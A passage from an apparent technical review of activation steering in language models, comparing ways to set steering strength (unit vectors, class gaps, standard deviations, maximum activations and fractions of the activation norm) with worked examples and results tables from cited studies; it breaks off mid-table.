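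Even if the added vector persists, it may no longer match the direction that later layers use. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared steering directions for the same property at different layers, in models with 28 to 34 layers. Most directions from distant layers were nearly at right angles to each other, except those for a risk-taking persona, which kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 over 14 to 16 layers.

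*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for reasoning at different layers and found that they improved performance by similar amounts. The shift caused by an early vector was soon nearly at right angles to the later layers' vectors, so the early vector did not work by turning into them. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), by contrast, a decoder vector from layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B steered about as strongly when added at earlier layers, which suggests that it persisted in a form the later layers could use. So far there seems to be no way to predict whether a vector will persist like this without testing it.

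*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* tested most directly whether equal relative strength means equal effect. It steered a 28-layer model along five directions at every layer in turn, scaling the addition to the same fraction of each layer's mean norm. The steered behavior appeared only within a band of layers. At layer 16, below the band, the strongest addition shortened the model's answers to 86% of their normal length, compared with 81% at layer 26. The addition was evidently large enough to disturb the model at layer 16, but it didn't produce the behavior.

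The effect also fell between its peak and the last layer. The mean norm fell from 411 at layer 27 to 285 at layer 28, but the addition shrank in proportion, so the study rules out a smaller relative addition as the cause. It offers no other explanation. One possibility is that an addition after the last block has no later attention heads to reinforce it.

### Rotating instead of adding

An addition changes the length of $h$ as well as its direction. If only the direction matters to the next block, the change in length looks like an unwanted side effect, and several methods remove it by rotating $h$ toward the steering vector. Let $\gamma$ be the cosine that $h$ should have after steering, and let $\hat u$ be the unit vector along the part of $h$ at right angles to $\hat v$. The rotated activation is

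$$h' = \|h\|\left(\gamma \hat v + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,\hat u\right)$$

*Angular Steering* (2025) argues for rotation partly because the coefficients of ordinary additions are very sensitive to the activation norm at each layer. It also notes that normalization already places every activation on a sphere. Rotating by a given angle has the same effect on the direction of $h$ at every norm. The angle can take any value, whereas an addition always turns $h$ by less than 180 degrees.

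*Spherical Steering* rotates activations along the shortest path on the sphere and reports gains of about 10% over addition on three multiple-choice benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. It also adjusts the steering strength according to how uncertain the model is, so keeping the norm fixed may not be the cause of the gains.

The argument from normalization has a weakness. Solving the cosine formula for $\eta$ gives the addition that reaches the same target cosine:

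$$\eta = \gamma\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - \kappa$$

For $\kappa = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.7$, this is an addition with $\eta = 0.98$. The addition and the rotation then produce vectors that point in the same direction and differ only in length, so the next block receives the same input from both and computes the same update. Any advantage of keeping the norm fixed has to come from what happens after the block adds that update to the residual stream.

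### Varying angle and norm separately

Aparin and Gaintseva tested this on the seven models whose norms they had measured, steering at 75% of each model's depth. They built difference-of-means vectors from 256 pairs of texts for each of four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment.

To find where the models store these concepts, they first trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the raw activation, on the activation scaled to length 1, and on the norm alone. Scaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes on the norm alone were right between 45% and 58% of the time, close to guessing. This held even for Gemma, whose norms vary widely between tokens. The architecture also leads us to expect this, since the next normalization would remove a concept stored only in the length of $h$.

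To separate the two parts of steering, they rotated each activation to a target cosine $\gamma$ and then multiplied its length by a factor $\beta$ between 0.9 and 1.2. They measured the change in a task score, such as the share of positive reviews, and the perplexity on Wikipedia text relative to the unsteered model. The table's second column gives the relative strength of an addition that would reach the same cosine from $\kappa = 0$.

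| Target cosine | Equivalent $\eta$ | Perplexity ratio, $\beta = 1$ | Perplexity ratio, $\beta = 1.2$ | Task change, $\beta = 1$ | Task change, $\beta = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 points | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

The angle accounts for most of the change in both perplexity and task score. At a target cosine of 0.7, a norm factor of 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 comparisons. Keeping the norm fixed gave a perplexity about 1.8 times as high. But 1.2 was the largest factor tested, so the best value may be higher. Perplexity at this cosine is 83.5 times the normal level, so the text is ruined with either norm factor, and the task score is worse than at a cosine of 0.5. At a cosine of 0.3, which gives most of the task improvement,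 the norm factor hardly matters.

The 70-billion-parameter model was more fragile than the average at high steering strength. At a cosine of 0.5, its perplexity was 19.2 times normal with the norm fixed and 11.2 times normal with a factor of 1.2.

In another test, they kept the norm and the cosine with $\hat v$ fixed and turned only the remainder of $h$ by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by about a further 22%. Turning the remainder toward directions in which activations vary a lot did more damage than turning it toward random ones. So the remainder's direction holds information the model needs, and strong steering leaves less room for it.

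Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm sets a token's capacity for information, so a longer activation can hold the concept without displacing everything else. The next block can't use this extra capacity, because it receives the same input for every $\beta$. A more mechanical explanation is that rotation shortens the token's own content. With $\kappa = 0$ and a target cosine of 0.7, the part of $h$ orthogonal to $\hat v$ shrinks to 71% of its original length. The updates from later blocks don't shrink to match, so they outweigh what the token already held. Setting $\beta = 1.2$ restores the orthogonal part to 86%. Ordinary addition leaves it at 100% and, at the same cosine, makes the whole activation 40% longer.

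This fits their direct comparison of rotations with additions that reached the same cosine on every token. The two methods gave similar results at low strength. At high strength, the additions had much lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy, with a similar average task score.

### What follows for methods that keep the norm fixed

For weak steering, adding and rotating have nearly the same effect on the text, because an addition with $\eta = 0.31$ lengthens $h$ by only about 5% when $\kappa = 0$. Rotation may even work slightly better, since at a target cosine of 0.1 the task score improved most when the norm was 10% shorter than normal. Strong steering works less well with a fixed norm, so a method that rotates should let the norm grow or treat it as a second setting. Aparin and Gaintseva give no rule for choosing that setting. They also tested only one layer per model, so the best norm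 might differ at other depths.

Rescaling activations to their original norm after a constant addition doesn't seem to help either. In the paper, additions with and without rescaling had similar perplexity and task scores, although according to the authors' summary of the work, rescaling made the text worse. Rotating the activation at every token by the same angle also preserves the norm, but it raised perplexity far more at high strength. A constant addition rotates activations less if they already point toward the concept, and using a fixed angle removes that difference.

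*Selective Steering* (2026) concludes the opposite, that exact norm preservation is essential, because its rotation formula steered far more effectively than one that let the norm change. But the two formulas may also differ in the direction they produce. Aparin and Gaintseva's sweep is a cleaner test because it changes only the length.

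## Fixed multipliers on unit-length and raw vectors

Some papers apply a fixed multiplier to a vector scaled to length 1, while others keep the vector's raw length or rescale it to a length measured in some other way.

### Unit-length vectors

With a unit-length steering vector, setting $\alpha = 50$ adds a vector of length 50 at any layer, on any token and for any concept. This is easy to reproduce, but it doesn't adjust for the size of $h$.

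In *FearCaut-Qwen*, mean activation norms at layers 22 to 24 range from about 244 to 391, so an addition of length 50 is 20% of the smallest norm and 13% of the largest. If the norm rises steadily over these layers, moving the same addition from layer 22 to layer 24 reduces its relative strength by more than a third. The user would have to raise $\alpha$ from 50 to 80 to compensate.

None of this matters if the layer never changes. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) studied requests that mildly conflict with a model's usual values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct answered 42 of 100 such requests with a clarifying question or something similar instead of doing the task. Jalal-Kamali built a difference-of-means vector for this behavior from half the requests, scaled it to length 1, and added it at layer 40 of 80 while the model answered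 the other half. The median activation norm at that layer was 12.1, which gives the relative strengths in the table.

| Coefficient | Relative strength | Requests met with a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0.99 | 0% |
| −6 | 0.50 | 4% |
| −3 | 0.25 | 16% |
| 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 12 | 0.99 | 86% |

The second column is the absolute value of the first divided by 12.1. With one model, one layer and one vector, converting to relative strength only rescales the axis, so the raw coefficient is enough to show that stronger steering produces more clarifying questions.

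Jalal-Kamali still had to measure the norm to know which coefficients were worth trying. In the *FearCaut-Qwen* model, adding a steering vector of length 12 would add only 3% to 5% of the norm at layers 22 to 24. The residual stream's width wouldn't have helped predict this, since Llama's activations have more entries than Qwen's (8,192 versus 3,584) but a norm at least 20 times smaller.

### Raw difference-of-means vectors

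The coefficient on a raw difference-of-means vector gives the size of the shift as a multiple of the gap between the two class means. In the earlier example, the average activation was $(6, 2)$ with the concept and $(3, -2)$ without it, so $v = (3, 4)$. Adding $1 \times v$ to the average without the concept gives the average with it, and adding $0.5 \times v$ goes halfway.

This holds only for the averages. An activation already at $(6, 2)$ moves to $(9, 6)$, which may be well outside the normal range.

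If the gap between the classes grows with depth at the same rate as the activation norm, the same $\alpha$ keeps the same relative strength. This would happen if a deeper layer's activations were a scaled-up copy of an earlier layer's.

The vectors in *FearCaut-Qwen* have lengths of 33 to 59. From the bottom to the top of each range, the vector length grows by a factor of 1.8 and the activation norm by 1.6. If both low values come from one layer and both high values from another, a coefficient of 1 has a relative strength of 13.5% at the first layer and 15.1% at the second. With a fixed length of 50, the relative strength would change much more, falling from 20% to 13%.

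This is weak evidence, though, because the paper gives ranges rather than a value for each layer. The range of vector lengths may also reflect differences between the three emotions studied. If the longest vector belonged to the layer with the smallest norm, the relative strength would fall from 24% to 8%.

The adjustment fails when the norm grows for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, if a layer enlarges the shared offset that Jorgensen and colleagues describe, the raw addition becomes weaker relative to the norm.

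A fixed multiplier on a raw vector also fails at layers where the activations don't yet encode whether the concept is present. *FearCaut-Qwen* trained a classifier at each layer to identify one of four emotion categories from the activation at the last prompt token. Accuracy was 25% at layer 0, which is chance, and 71% at layer 22. Every prompt ended the same way, so the earliest activations at that position contained almost no information about the image. A raw difference of means taken there would be close to zero, so an ordinary coefficient would have almost no effect.

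Scaling that vector to length 1 would only enlarge the noise left in the difference until it was as long as a good steering vector. The raw length is worth recording even when the experiment uses unit vectors, because an unusually short vector suggests that the two classes barely differ at that layer.

Noise can also make a raw vector too long. Suppose activations typically lie a distance $s$ from their class average, and the two groups contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ independent texts. The expected squared length of the measured difference is

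$$\|v_{\text{true}}\|^2 + s^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

With $s = 100$ and a concept that makes no difference, two groups of 10 texts still give a vector about 45 units long, while two groups of 200 give one about 10 units long. A coefficient of 1 can therefore add a longer vector just because the sample was small. Using pairs of nearly identical texts, as Panickssery and colleagues do, reduces the problem.

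Even with good samples, the vector's share of the norm varies between models, as Wu, Zhao and Chen found in the Qwen3 family.

### One common length for all behaviors

The lengths of raw vectors also differ between behaviors at the same layer. A coefficient of 2 might then push refusal much further than sycophancy, and comparing the two would mix up the effect of direction with the effect of length.

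Raj removes this difference by averaging the lengths of all the behavior vectors at a layer and rescaling each vector to that average:

$$m_\ell = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\|v_{b,\ell}\|, \qquad \tilde v_{b,\ell} = m_\ell\,\frac{v_{b,\ell}}{\|v_{b,\ell}\|}$$

Here $B$ is the set of behaviors and $v_{b,\ell}$ is the raw vector for behavior $b$ at layer $\ell$. If the raw vectors for three behaviors have lengths 2, 4 and 6, then $m_\ell = 4$, and a coefficient of 1 adds a vector of length 4 for each behavior. Raj could therefore test all seven behaviors with the same nine coefficients, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5.

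The drawback is that a coefficient of 1 no longer equals each behavior's own class gap. In the example, it equals two gaps for the first behavior and two thirds of a gap for the third. The common length also depends on which behaviors are in the set, so including another behavior with a long vector would lengthen the additions for all the others.

Using each concept's own gap as the unit doesn't make concepts respond equally either. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, steering by half a gap left the model usable for fear and happiness. For sadness, that coefficient and every larger one tested made the model label at least 98.6% of images as sad.

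Rescaling within a layer doesn't make layers comparable, which affects Raj's search for the best one. Raj first steers at every layer with coefficients of −1 and 1 and finds the layer where the two produce the largest difference in behavior. The relative strength in this pass is $m_\ell / r_\ell$, which can vary from layer to layer. A layer might therefore show the largest difference because its vectors are long compared with its activations, not because the behavior is easier to steer there.

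Raj then tries all nine coefficients at nine layers around the winning one. That should reduce the bias, since those layers can be compared at their best coefficients. But layers outside that window are not retested.

### Standard deviations as the unit

Another unit comes from how much activations normally vary along the steering direction. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, use it to make LLaMA 7B more truthful. They steer the outputs of attention heads instead of the residual stream itself. Each output is a short vector $z$, which a matrix then maps into the residual stream. The intervention changes $z$ to

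$$z' = z + \alpha\,\sigma\,\hat\theta$$

where $\hat\theta$ is a unit vector pointing from false answers toward true ones, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $z \cdot \hat\theta$ over a sample of answers. All the steered heads share one $\alpha$, but each has its own $\sigma$. With $\alpha = 15$, a head with $\sigma = 0.2$ shifts by 3 units and a head with $\sigma = 0.6$ shifts by 9.

Li and colleagues initially settled on $\alpha = 15$ for 48 heads. Fifteen standard deviations is a large shift along one direction, but $\sigma$ measures variation only in that direction, and each head's output has 128 entries. If the output varied equally in all directions, its typical distance from the average would be $\sqrt{128}\,\sigma$, or about $11\sigma$, and the shift would be only about a third longer than that.

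A shift of $15\sigma$ is still very large compared with the gap between the class averages. A classifier using the most informative head separated true from false answers with 83% accuracy. If both classes have normal distributions of equal width, their averages are about $1.4\sigma$ apart, so the shift covers roughly eleven gaps. *FearCaut-Qwen* used half a gap. The model can probably tolerate the larger shift because it affects only 48 of 1,024 heads, each of which supplies a small part of the residual stream.

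The number of heads steered matters as much as the coefficient. In a later comparison by Li and colleagues, the best coefficient was 20 when they steered only the selected heads but 5 when they steered every head. Steering only the selected heads also gave better answers, with a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness of 42.3%, against 35.4% for all heads and 30.5% without steering. A coefficient such as "20 standard deviations" therefore specifies the strength of the steering only when reported with the number of heads.

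The standard deviation adjusts for differences between heads but not between tokens. For a given $\alpha$, the shifts from all the heads in a layer add up to one constant vector in the residual stream. Li and colleagues point out that a user can store this vector in the model's bias terms, which are constants that the model adds on every run. The method is thus a fixed multiplier like the others, and the shift is still smaller relative to the activation on tokens with larger norms.

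They had no theory to predict the best coefficient, so they found it by search. As $\alpha$ increased, the combined score rose and then fell. Stronger steering made the model more truthful partly by making it answer "I have no comment" more often.

### The largest activation as the unit

For sparse autoencoder features, researchers often choose steering strengths relative to the feature's maximum activation on a large sample of text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) expresses its settings as multiples of this maximum, but sets the feature to the chosen value instead of adding to it.

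Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, use the same unit for additions. Their benchmark covers 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, with two layers in each model. The intervention is

$$h' = h + f\,a_{\max}\,\hat v$$

where $f$ is the steering factor and $a_{\max}$ is the concept's largest activation. For autoencoder features, this maximum comes from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. For a difference-of-means vector, the activation is the projection $h \cdot \hat v$, and the maximum comes from the benchmark's own texts. A factor of 1 then raises every token's projection by as much as the highest projection in the sample. A token that already had that projection ends up with twice as much.

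This unit accounts for differences in scale between features. Setting $f = 2$ adds 10 to a feature that peaks at 5 and 100 to one that peaks at 50.

But a maximum depends on a single token and can only rise as the sample grows. It is especially unreliable for projections in models with massive activations. For example, a first token with 300 times the usual norm and a cosine of 0.01 with the steering vector has a projection of three times the usual norm. An ordinary token could not reach that even if it pointed exactly along $\hat v$. Anyone who uses this unit should leave such first tokens out of the sample.

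The user also can't determine which factor to choose from the largest activation alone. Using it as the unit gave Wu and colleagues a sensible range to search. For every concept and method, they tried 14 factors, chose the best one on five instructions, and tested it on five others.

Larger factors made the model worse at following instructions with every method. As the factor increased, the concept became more prominent in the answers and then less so at the earlier layers, but mostly kept becoming more prominent at the later ones. This difference may be because the same factors produced relatively weaker additions at the later layers, where norms are usually larger, or because strong steering does less damage when fewer layers remain to process the altered activations.

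The benchmark also includes a supervised steering vector whose length is learned during training. Training adds this vector to $h$ without a separate coefficient and adjusts it until the model produces the desired text. Wu and colleagues left the vector's length free because they found the method hard to use when they forced the length to be 1. Training doesn't guarantee a good length, since this vector still had the lowest average score of any steering method, at 0.026 out of 2.

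Autoencoder features scored 0.165 and difference-of-means vectors 0.239, while prompting the model scored 0.894. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled the autoencoder features with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a method of fine-tuning a small set of added weights. Poorly chosen or badly labelled features, rather than the choice of unit, seem to explain much of the low autoencoder score.

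### The same addition in different units

At a single layer, all these units can describe the same intervention. The table below uses invented measurements for two layers of one model. At layer A, the activation norm is 300, the raw vector has length 45, the common length is 60, the standard deviation along the direction is 20, and the largest activation is 90. At layer B, these values are 480, 60, 90, 40 and 100. The second column gives the coefficient that adds 30 units at layer A, and the last two columns show the effect of keeping that coefficient at layer B.

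| Unit | Coefficient | Added length at B | Relative strength at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1 | 30 | 30 | 6.3% |
| Raw difference of means | 0.67 | 40 | 8.3% |
| Common length | 0.5 | 45 | 9.4% |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 | 60 | 12.5% |
| Largest activation | 0.33 | 33 | 6.9% |
| Activation norm | 0.1 | 48 | 10% |

Every row has a relative strength of 10% at layer A. The choice of unit matters only when the user reuses the coefficient at another layer, where each unit has changed by a different amount. Real measurements could put the rows in a different order, but using the activation norm as the unit always keeps the relative strength constant.

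### The objection to using the activation norm

*FearCaut-Qwen* argues against the activation norm as a unit. It writes the intervention as

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\rho\,\hat v$$

and considers two values for the reference length $\rho$. Setting $\rho = \|v\|$ gives the ordinary raw addition $\alpha v$, since $\|v\|\hat v = v$. One unit of $\alpha$ is then the observed difference between the average activation for frightening images and the average for neutral ones. Setting $\rho = \|h\|$ makes one unit equal to the whole activation norm.

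The second choice makes one unit about seven times longer than the first. The paper rejects it because additions of that size would push activations far outside their range during training.

The factor of seven is correct, but it comes from setting $\alpha = 1$, not from using the activation norm as the unit. In that unit, a coefficient of 0.15 adds a vector of length 37 to 59, almost the same as the raw vector's 33 to 59. The size of the coefficient is the relative strength, so at any one layer a user can make the same additions with either unit. The study's final setting of $\pm 0.5$ is a relative strength of about 0.07. That was enough to change how the model assessed photographs of earthquake-damaged buildings. Adding the fear vector raised the share of unsafe buildings it flagged from 27% to 76%, and subtracting the vector reduced the share to zero.

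Using the class gap as the unit has the advantage of tying the coefficient to a difference that occurs in real data, but it doesn't guarantee that one unit is a safe amount. In the study's tests on emotional images, a coefficient of 1 reduced average accuracy across the four classes from 61% to 34%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The model labelled only 18% of the images as fearful at that setting, so the drop was not only due to it labelling too many images as fearful.

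One likely reason is that the study measured the gap at the last prompt token but added the vector throughout the prompt and the answer. It also defined a separate vector for each of layers 22 to 24. If it added all three in one run, the additions could total nearly a fifth of the norm by layer 24, even with a coefficient of 0.5.

In Jalal-Kamali's experiment on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the largest additions were 99% of the median activation norm, and the answers reportedly stayed fluent and on topic. That relative strength is more than six times the one at which the *FearCaut-Qwen* model lost most of its accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tests and vectors, but it is evidence against treating any particular fraction of the norm as a universal limit.

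## Coefficients set as a fraction of the activation norm

In this scheme the user chooses the relative strength $\eta$, and a measurement of the activation norm determines the length of the addition.

### The calibration procedure

1. Choose the layer and token positions to steer, and collect calibration text that resembles what the steered model will read and write.
2. Run the unsteered model on this text. Record $\|h\|$ at the same point in the layer, and at the same token positions, where the addition will happen.
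3. Average the recorded norms to get $r_\ell$.
4. Divide the steering vector by its length to get $\hat v$.
5. While the model runs, replace $h$ at each steered position with

$$h' = h + \eta\, r_\ell\, \hat v$$

Setting $\eta = 0.2$ adds a vector of norm 60 at a layer where $r_\ell = 300$ and one of norm 96 where $r_\ell = 480$. Every steering vector for the same layer and token positions can use the same $r_\ell$.

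It is easy to measure the norm at the wrong point. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which steers a model on the tokens of an image, adds its vectors to the residual stream before a layer. Raj works with the stream after the layer, so the same layer number can refer to two different vectors. The error can be large near the end of a model. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, for example, steering at layer 28 with the norm from layer 27 would make every addition 44% too long.

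### Which text and tokens to measure

Aparin and Gaintseva found that the average norm of generated tokens hardly changes with position in most instruction-tuned models. The norms of prompt tokens depend strongly on position, especially near the start. If steering begins with the answer, as in Raj's experiments, calibration should therefore use the norms of answer tokens generated without steering.

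Calibration text for chat models should also use the model's chat template, which adds markers around each turn and ends every prompt with the same few tokens. If the steering vector is added only at the last prompt token, the relevant norm is that of a template token, whereas plain text would give the norm of an ordinary word or punctuation mark.

A small sample of prompts is often enough to estimate the average norm. If norms have a coefficient of variation $c$, their average over $n$ independent prompts has a relative standard error of about $c/\sqrt{n}$. For the last prompt token of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, $c$ is about 8%, so 16 prompts give a standard error of 2%. For Gemma 2 9B Instruct, where $c$ is 53%, it would take about 700 prompts to get the same standard error. A larger sample doesn't help if the prompts are the wrong kind of text.

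### One very long first token

If the outlier in the earlier 100-token example is the first token, with a norm of 10,000, and the other 99 tokens each have a norm of 100, the average norm is 199. Scaling by this average makes every addition about twice as large as scaling by the ordinary tokens' norm would. Setting $\eta = 0.2$ then adds about 40 units to each ordinary token, which is a relative strength of about 0.4.

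The size of the error depends on the length of the calibration prompts. With the same two norms, a 20-token prompt gives an average of 595 and a 1,000-token prompt gives 110. Aparin and Gaintseva saw this dilution in real models, where the first few tokens dominated the variation in norms over short stretches of a prompt but had less influence as more tokens entered the sample. Calibrating the same layer on short questions and on long articles could therefore give very different values of $r_\ell$.

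The choice of average matters too. The table compares four estimates for the 100-token prompt, all with $\eta = 0.2$.

| Estimate of $r_\ell$ | Value | Relative strength on an ordinary token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 199 | 0.40 |
| Root mean square of all tokens | 1,005 | 2.01 |
| Median of all tokens | 100 | 0.20 |
| Mean without the first token | 100 | 0.20 |

The root mean square squares each norm before averaging, which gives outliers even more weight than the mean does. It equals the mean multiplied by $\sqrt{1+c^2}$, where $c$ is the coefficient of variation of the norms. When $c$ is 10%, the root mean square is only 0.5% larger than the mean. Over all prompt tokens in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, where $c$ is 479%, it would be nearly five times the mean.

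The simplest way to keep outliers from inflating the mean norm is to leave out the first token, but this doesn't remove outliers later in the prompt. Using the median limits the effect of both, as long as most tokens have ordinary norms. Measuring only the tokens to be steered also avoids the outliers if those tokens are all in the answer. If the mean and median differ by more than a few percent, a few activations with very large norms are probably responsible.

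*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) uses another estimate. It averages the activations themselves over all tokens in its dataset and takes the length of the resulting vector. This length can be much smaller than the average norm, because activations that point in different directions partly cancel. For example, $(3, 4)$ and $(3, -4)$ both have length 5, but their average is $(3, 0)$, with length 3. The estimate mostly reflects the offset that all activations share, so a coefficient of 1 in this unit can't be read as a relative strength of 1. Outliers can distort this estimate too. In the 100-token example, the first token alone contributes a vector of length 100 to the average activation.

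*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) steers how models respond to moral questions. It reports a norm of about 430 at layer 10 of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with weights compressed to 4 bits, compared with about 50 at 16-bit precision. Shi attributes the gap to the compression, but a calibration error may explain it. Based on the higher norm, Shi concludes that coefficients of 40 to 60 have relative strengths of 0.09 to 0.14.

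This explanation is doubtful. Shi compressed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in the same way and needed a coefficient of only 2 for the same relative strength, which implies a norm of 14 to 22. If compression enlarged norms ninefold, Llama's uncompressed norm at that layer would be about 2. Informal measurements of the model put the norm close to the layer's index, which would make it about 11 at layer 11, where Shi found the clearest direction for Llama. Including Qwen's first token in the average could produce a gap this large even if compression had no effect.

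The difference matters because Shi adds the vector to the last prompt token. If that token's norm is near 50, a coefficient of 60 has a relative strength of 1.2 rather than 0.14. Anyone who reuses the setting should measure the norm again at the last prompt token, using the compressed model.

### Scaling by each token's own norm

The procedure above adds the same vector to every token. Xenos and colleagues instead use per-token scaling, which replaces the layer average with the norm of the token being steered:

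$$h' = h + \eta\,\|h\|\,\hat v$$

They chose it because no fixed $\alpha$ suits every layer and model family. That justifies scaling by a norm, but scaling by the layer average would solve the same problem. The two methods differ only when norms vary between tokens at the same layer, as in this example with a layer average of 100 and $\eta = 0.2$:

| Token's norm | Addition from layer average | Relative strength | Addition from own norm | Relative strength |
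|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 25% | 16 | 20% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 | 20% |
| 120 | 20 | 16.7% | 24 | 20% |

A coefficient based on the layer's average norm adds the same vector to every token's activation, so the differences between tokens don't change and every projection onto $\hat v$ rises by 20. Per-token scaling adds a vector whose length is a fixed fraction of each token's norm, so tokens that start at the same angle to the steering vector turn by the same amount. The change is then more uniform for the next block, which reads normalized activations.

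During generation, the choice probably matters little for most instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, whose norms vary little across generated tokens. It matters more for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose norms vary widely.

Per-token scaling can also be risky when the steering vector is added to every prompt token. At $\eta = 0.2$, a first token with a norm of 10,000 receives an addition of 2,000 units. Late blocks normally cancel this token's massive activation, but they are unlikely to cancel the added 2,000. A constant addition of 20 units would barely affect this token. Xenos and colleagues avoid the problem by steering generated tokens, but anyone who applies their formula to a prompt should skip the first position.

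Unlike a constant addition, per-token scaling can't go into the model's bias terms, because the model has to compute each norm as it runs. This adds very little computation, though.

For each image, *Fitting Vision Adapters* averages the norms of the tokens it will steer and multiplies that average by the chosen fraction. All steered tokens in an image receive the same added vector, but its length varies from image to image, and no separate calibration set is needed. The average can be computed before steering because the model processes all the image's tokens before it writes an answer. During generation, the norms of later tokens don't exist yet, so the average would have to come from earlier tokens or from calibration.

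Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, take adaptation further. They argue that a constant addition ignores differences in activation size between inputs and can distort useful directions. Their method selects at most 100 individual entries of the model's activations and multiplies each by a factor:

$$x_i' = (1 + \gamma_i)\,x_i$$

Steering adds $\gamma_i x_i$ to each entry $x_i$ of the activation. The coefficient $\gamma_i$ comes from comparing pairs of good and bad answers and counting how often $x_i$ is higher for the good one. If this happens in 90% of pairs, $\gamma_i$ is 0.9 times a global strength. If $x_i$ is usually lower for the good answer, $\gamma_i$ is negative. At a global strength of 1, an entry with $\gamma_i = 0.9$ would go from 2 to 3.8, but from 0.1 to only 0.19.

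Scaling an entry by its own value can move it in the wrong direction or leave it unchanged. An entry of −2 would go to −3.8, even though the good answers tend to have higher values, and an entry of zero would stay at zero. Adding $\eta\|h\|\hat v$, which scales by the norm of $h$ instead, always moves the activation toward the concept, whatever the signs of its entries.

Feng and colleagues report that their method outperforms steering whole blocks, but much of the gain may come from choosing good entries. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, steering a single entry of one attention head raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 70.5% to 74.5%. The best method that steered the whole head reached 73.7%. This comparison supports steering fewer entries but doesn't test whether multiplying them works better than adding a constant.

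### Dividing by the square root of the width

A variant that appeared informally in June 2026 removes the need to choose $\eta$. It sets the coefficient on a unit-length vector to

$$\alpha = \frac{r_\ell}{\sqrt d}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in $h$. For a single activation, dividing the norm by $\sqrt d$ gives the root mean square of its entries:

$$\frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt d} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

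The activation $(3, 4)$, for instance, has a norm of 5 and a root-mean-square entry of $5/\sqrt 2 \approx 3.5$. The variant therefore gives the whole added vector a norm about equal to the size of one typical entry of $h$.

Dividing $\alpha$ by $r_\ell$ gives a relative strength of $1/\sqrt d$ at every layer. For $d = 4{,}096$, this is 1/64, or about 1.6%. It would be 3.6% for GPT-2 Small ($d = 768$) and 1.1% for Llama 3.3 70B ($d = 8{,}192$). The rule corrects for differences in norm between layers but makes the relative strength depend on the model's width.

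The argument for $\sqrt d$ is based on the size of the projection of $h$ onto a random direction. The squared projections of $h$ onto $d$ perpendicular unit vectors add up to $\|h\|^2$, so they average $\|h\|^2/d$. The projection onto a random direction is therefore typically about $\|h\|/\sqrt d$ in size, and the rule moves each activation by roughly that amount.

But a steering vector comes from comparing texts with and without a concept, so activations may vary much more along it than along a random direction. Measuring the actual variation in the calibration run is easy and would make the estimate for a random direction unnecessary. The typical size of a projection also doesn't determine how large a shift changes behavior. Li and colleagues settled on 15 standard deviations for their truthfulness directions, although they steered only some attention heads.

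Whether $\eta$ should change with model width depends on how steering works. If behavior depends on the angle by which $h$ turns, wide and narrow models need the same $\eta$, and the division by $\sqrt d$ is a mistake. If behavior depends instead on how far $h$ moves relative to its normal variation along $\hat v$, a smaller $\eta$ could be right for wider models, because the same norm spread over more dimensions leaves less variation in each.

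The proposer tested the rule on instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, steering toward and away from safe answers to harmful requests. A multiplier of 1 raised Qwen's safety score from 89.6% to 97.3% and Gemma's from 98.9% to 100%. All four models collapsed at a multiplier of 3. The tests were informal, and another language model acted as the judge. The results can't show whether dividing by $\sqrt d$ is better than using a constant $\eta$ unless the models differ a lot in width.

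Three times 1.6% could ruin a model because the experiment steered many layers at once, from 40% to 90% of the model's depth, and additions in a shared direction accumulate. In a 32-layer model, this range covers about 16 layers. If the norm grew by 4.5% per layer and every addition survived in full, the additions would total 18% of the norm by the last steered layer, or 55% with a multiplier of 3. The real total is probably lower, since the directions can differ between layers and later blocks may cancel part of each addition. Still, the total strength is hard to judge from a per-layer $\eta$ without the number of steered layers.

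### Fractions in published work

The table lists relative strengths from 2025 and 2026. The values for *FearCaut-Qwen* and Jalal-Kamali are conversions from other units. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), in the fourth row, estimates $r_\ell$ from 40 images that it doesn't use elsewhere. It adds its vectors to the tokens of a photograph, then asks the model how the person in the photograph feels.

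| Source | Model and layer | Tokens steered | Vector | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FearCaut-Qwen* | Qwen, layers 22 to 24 | prompt and answer | difference of means | 0.07 |
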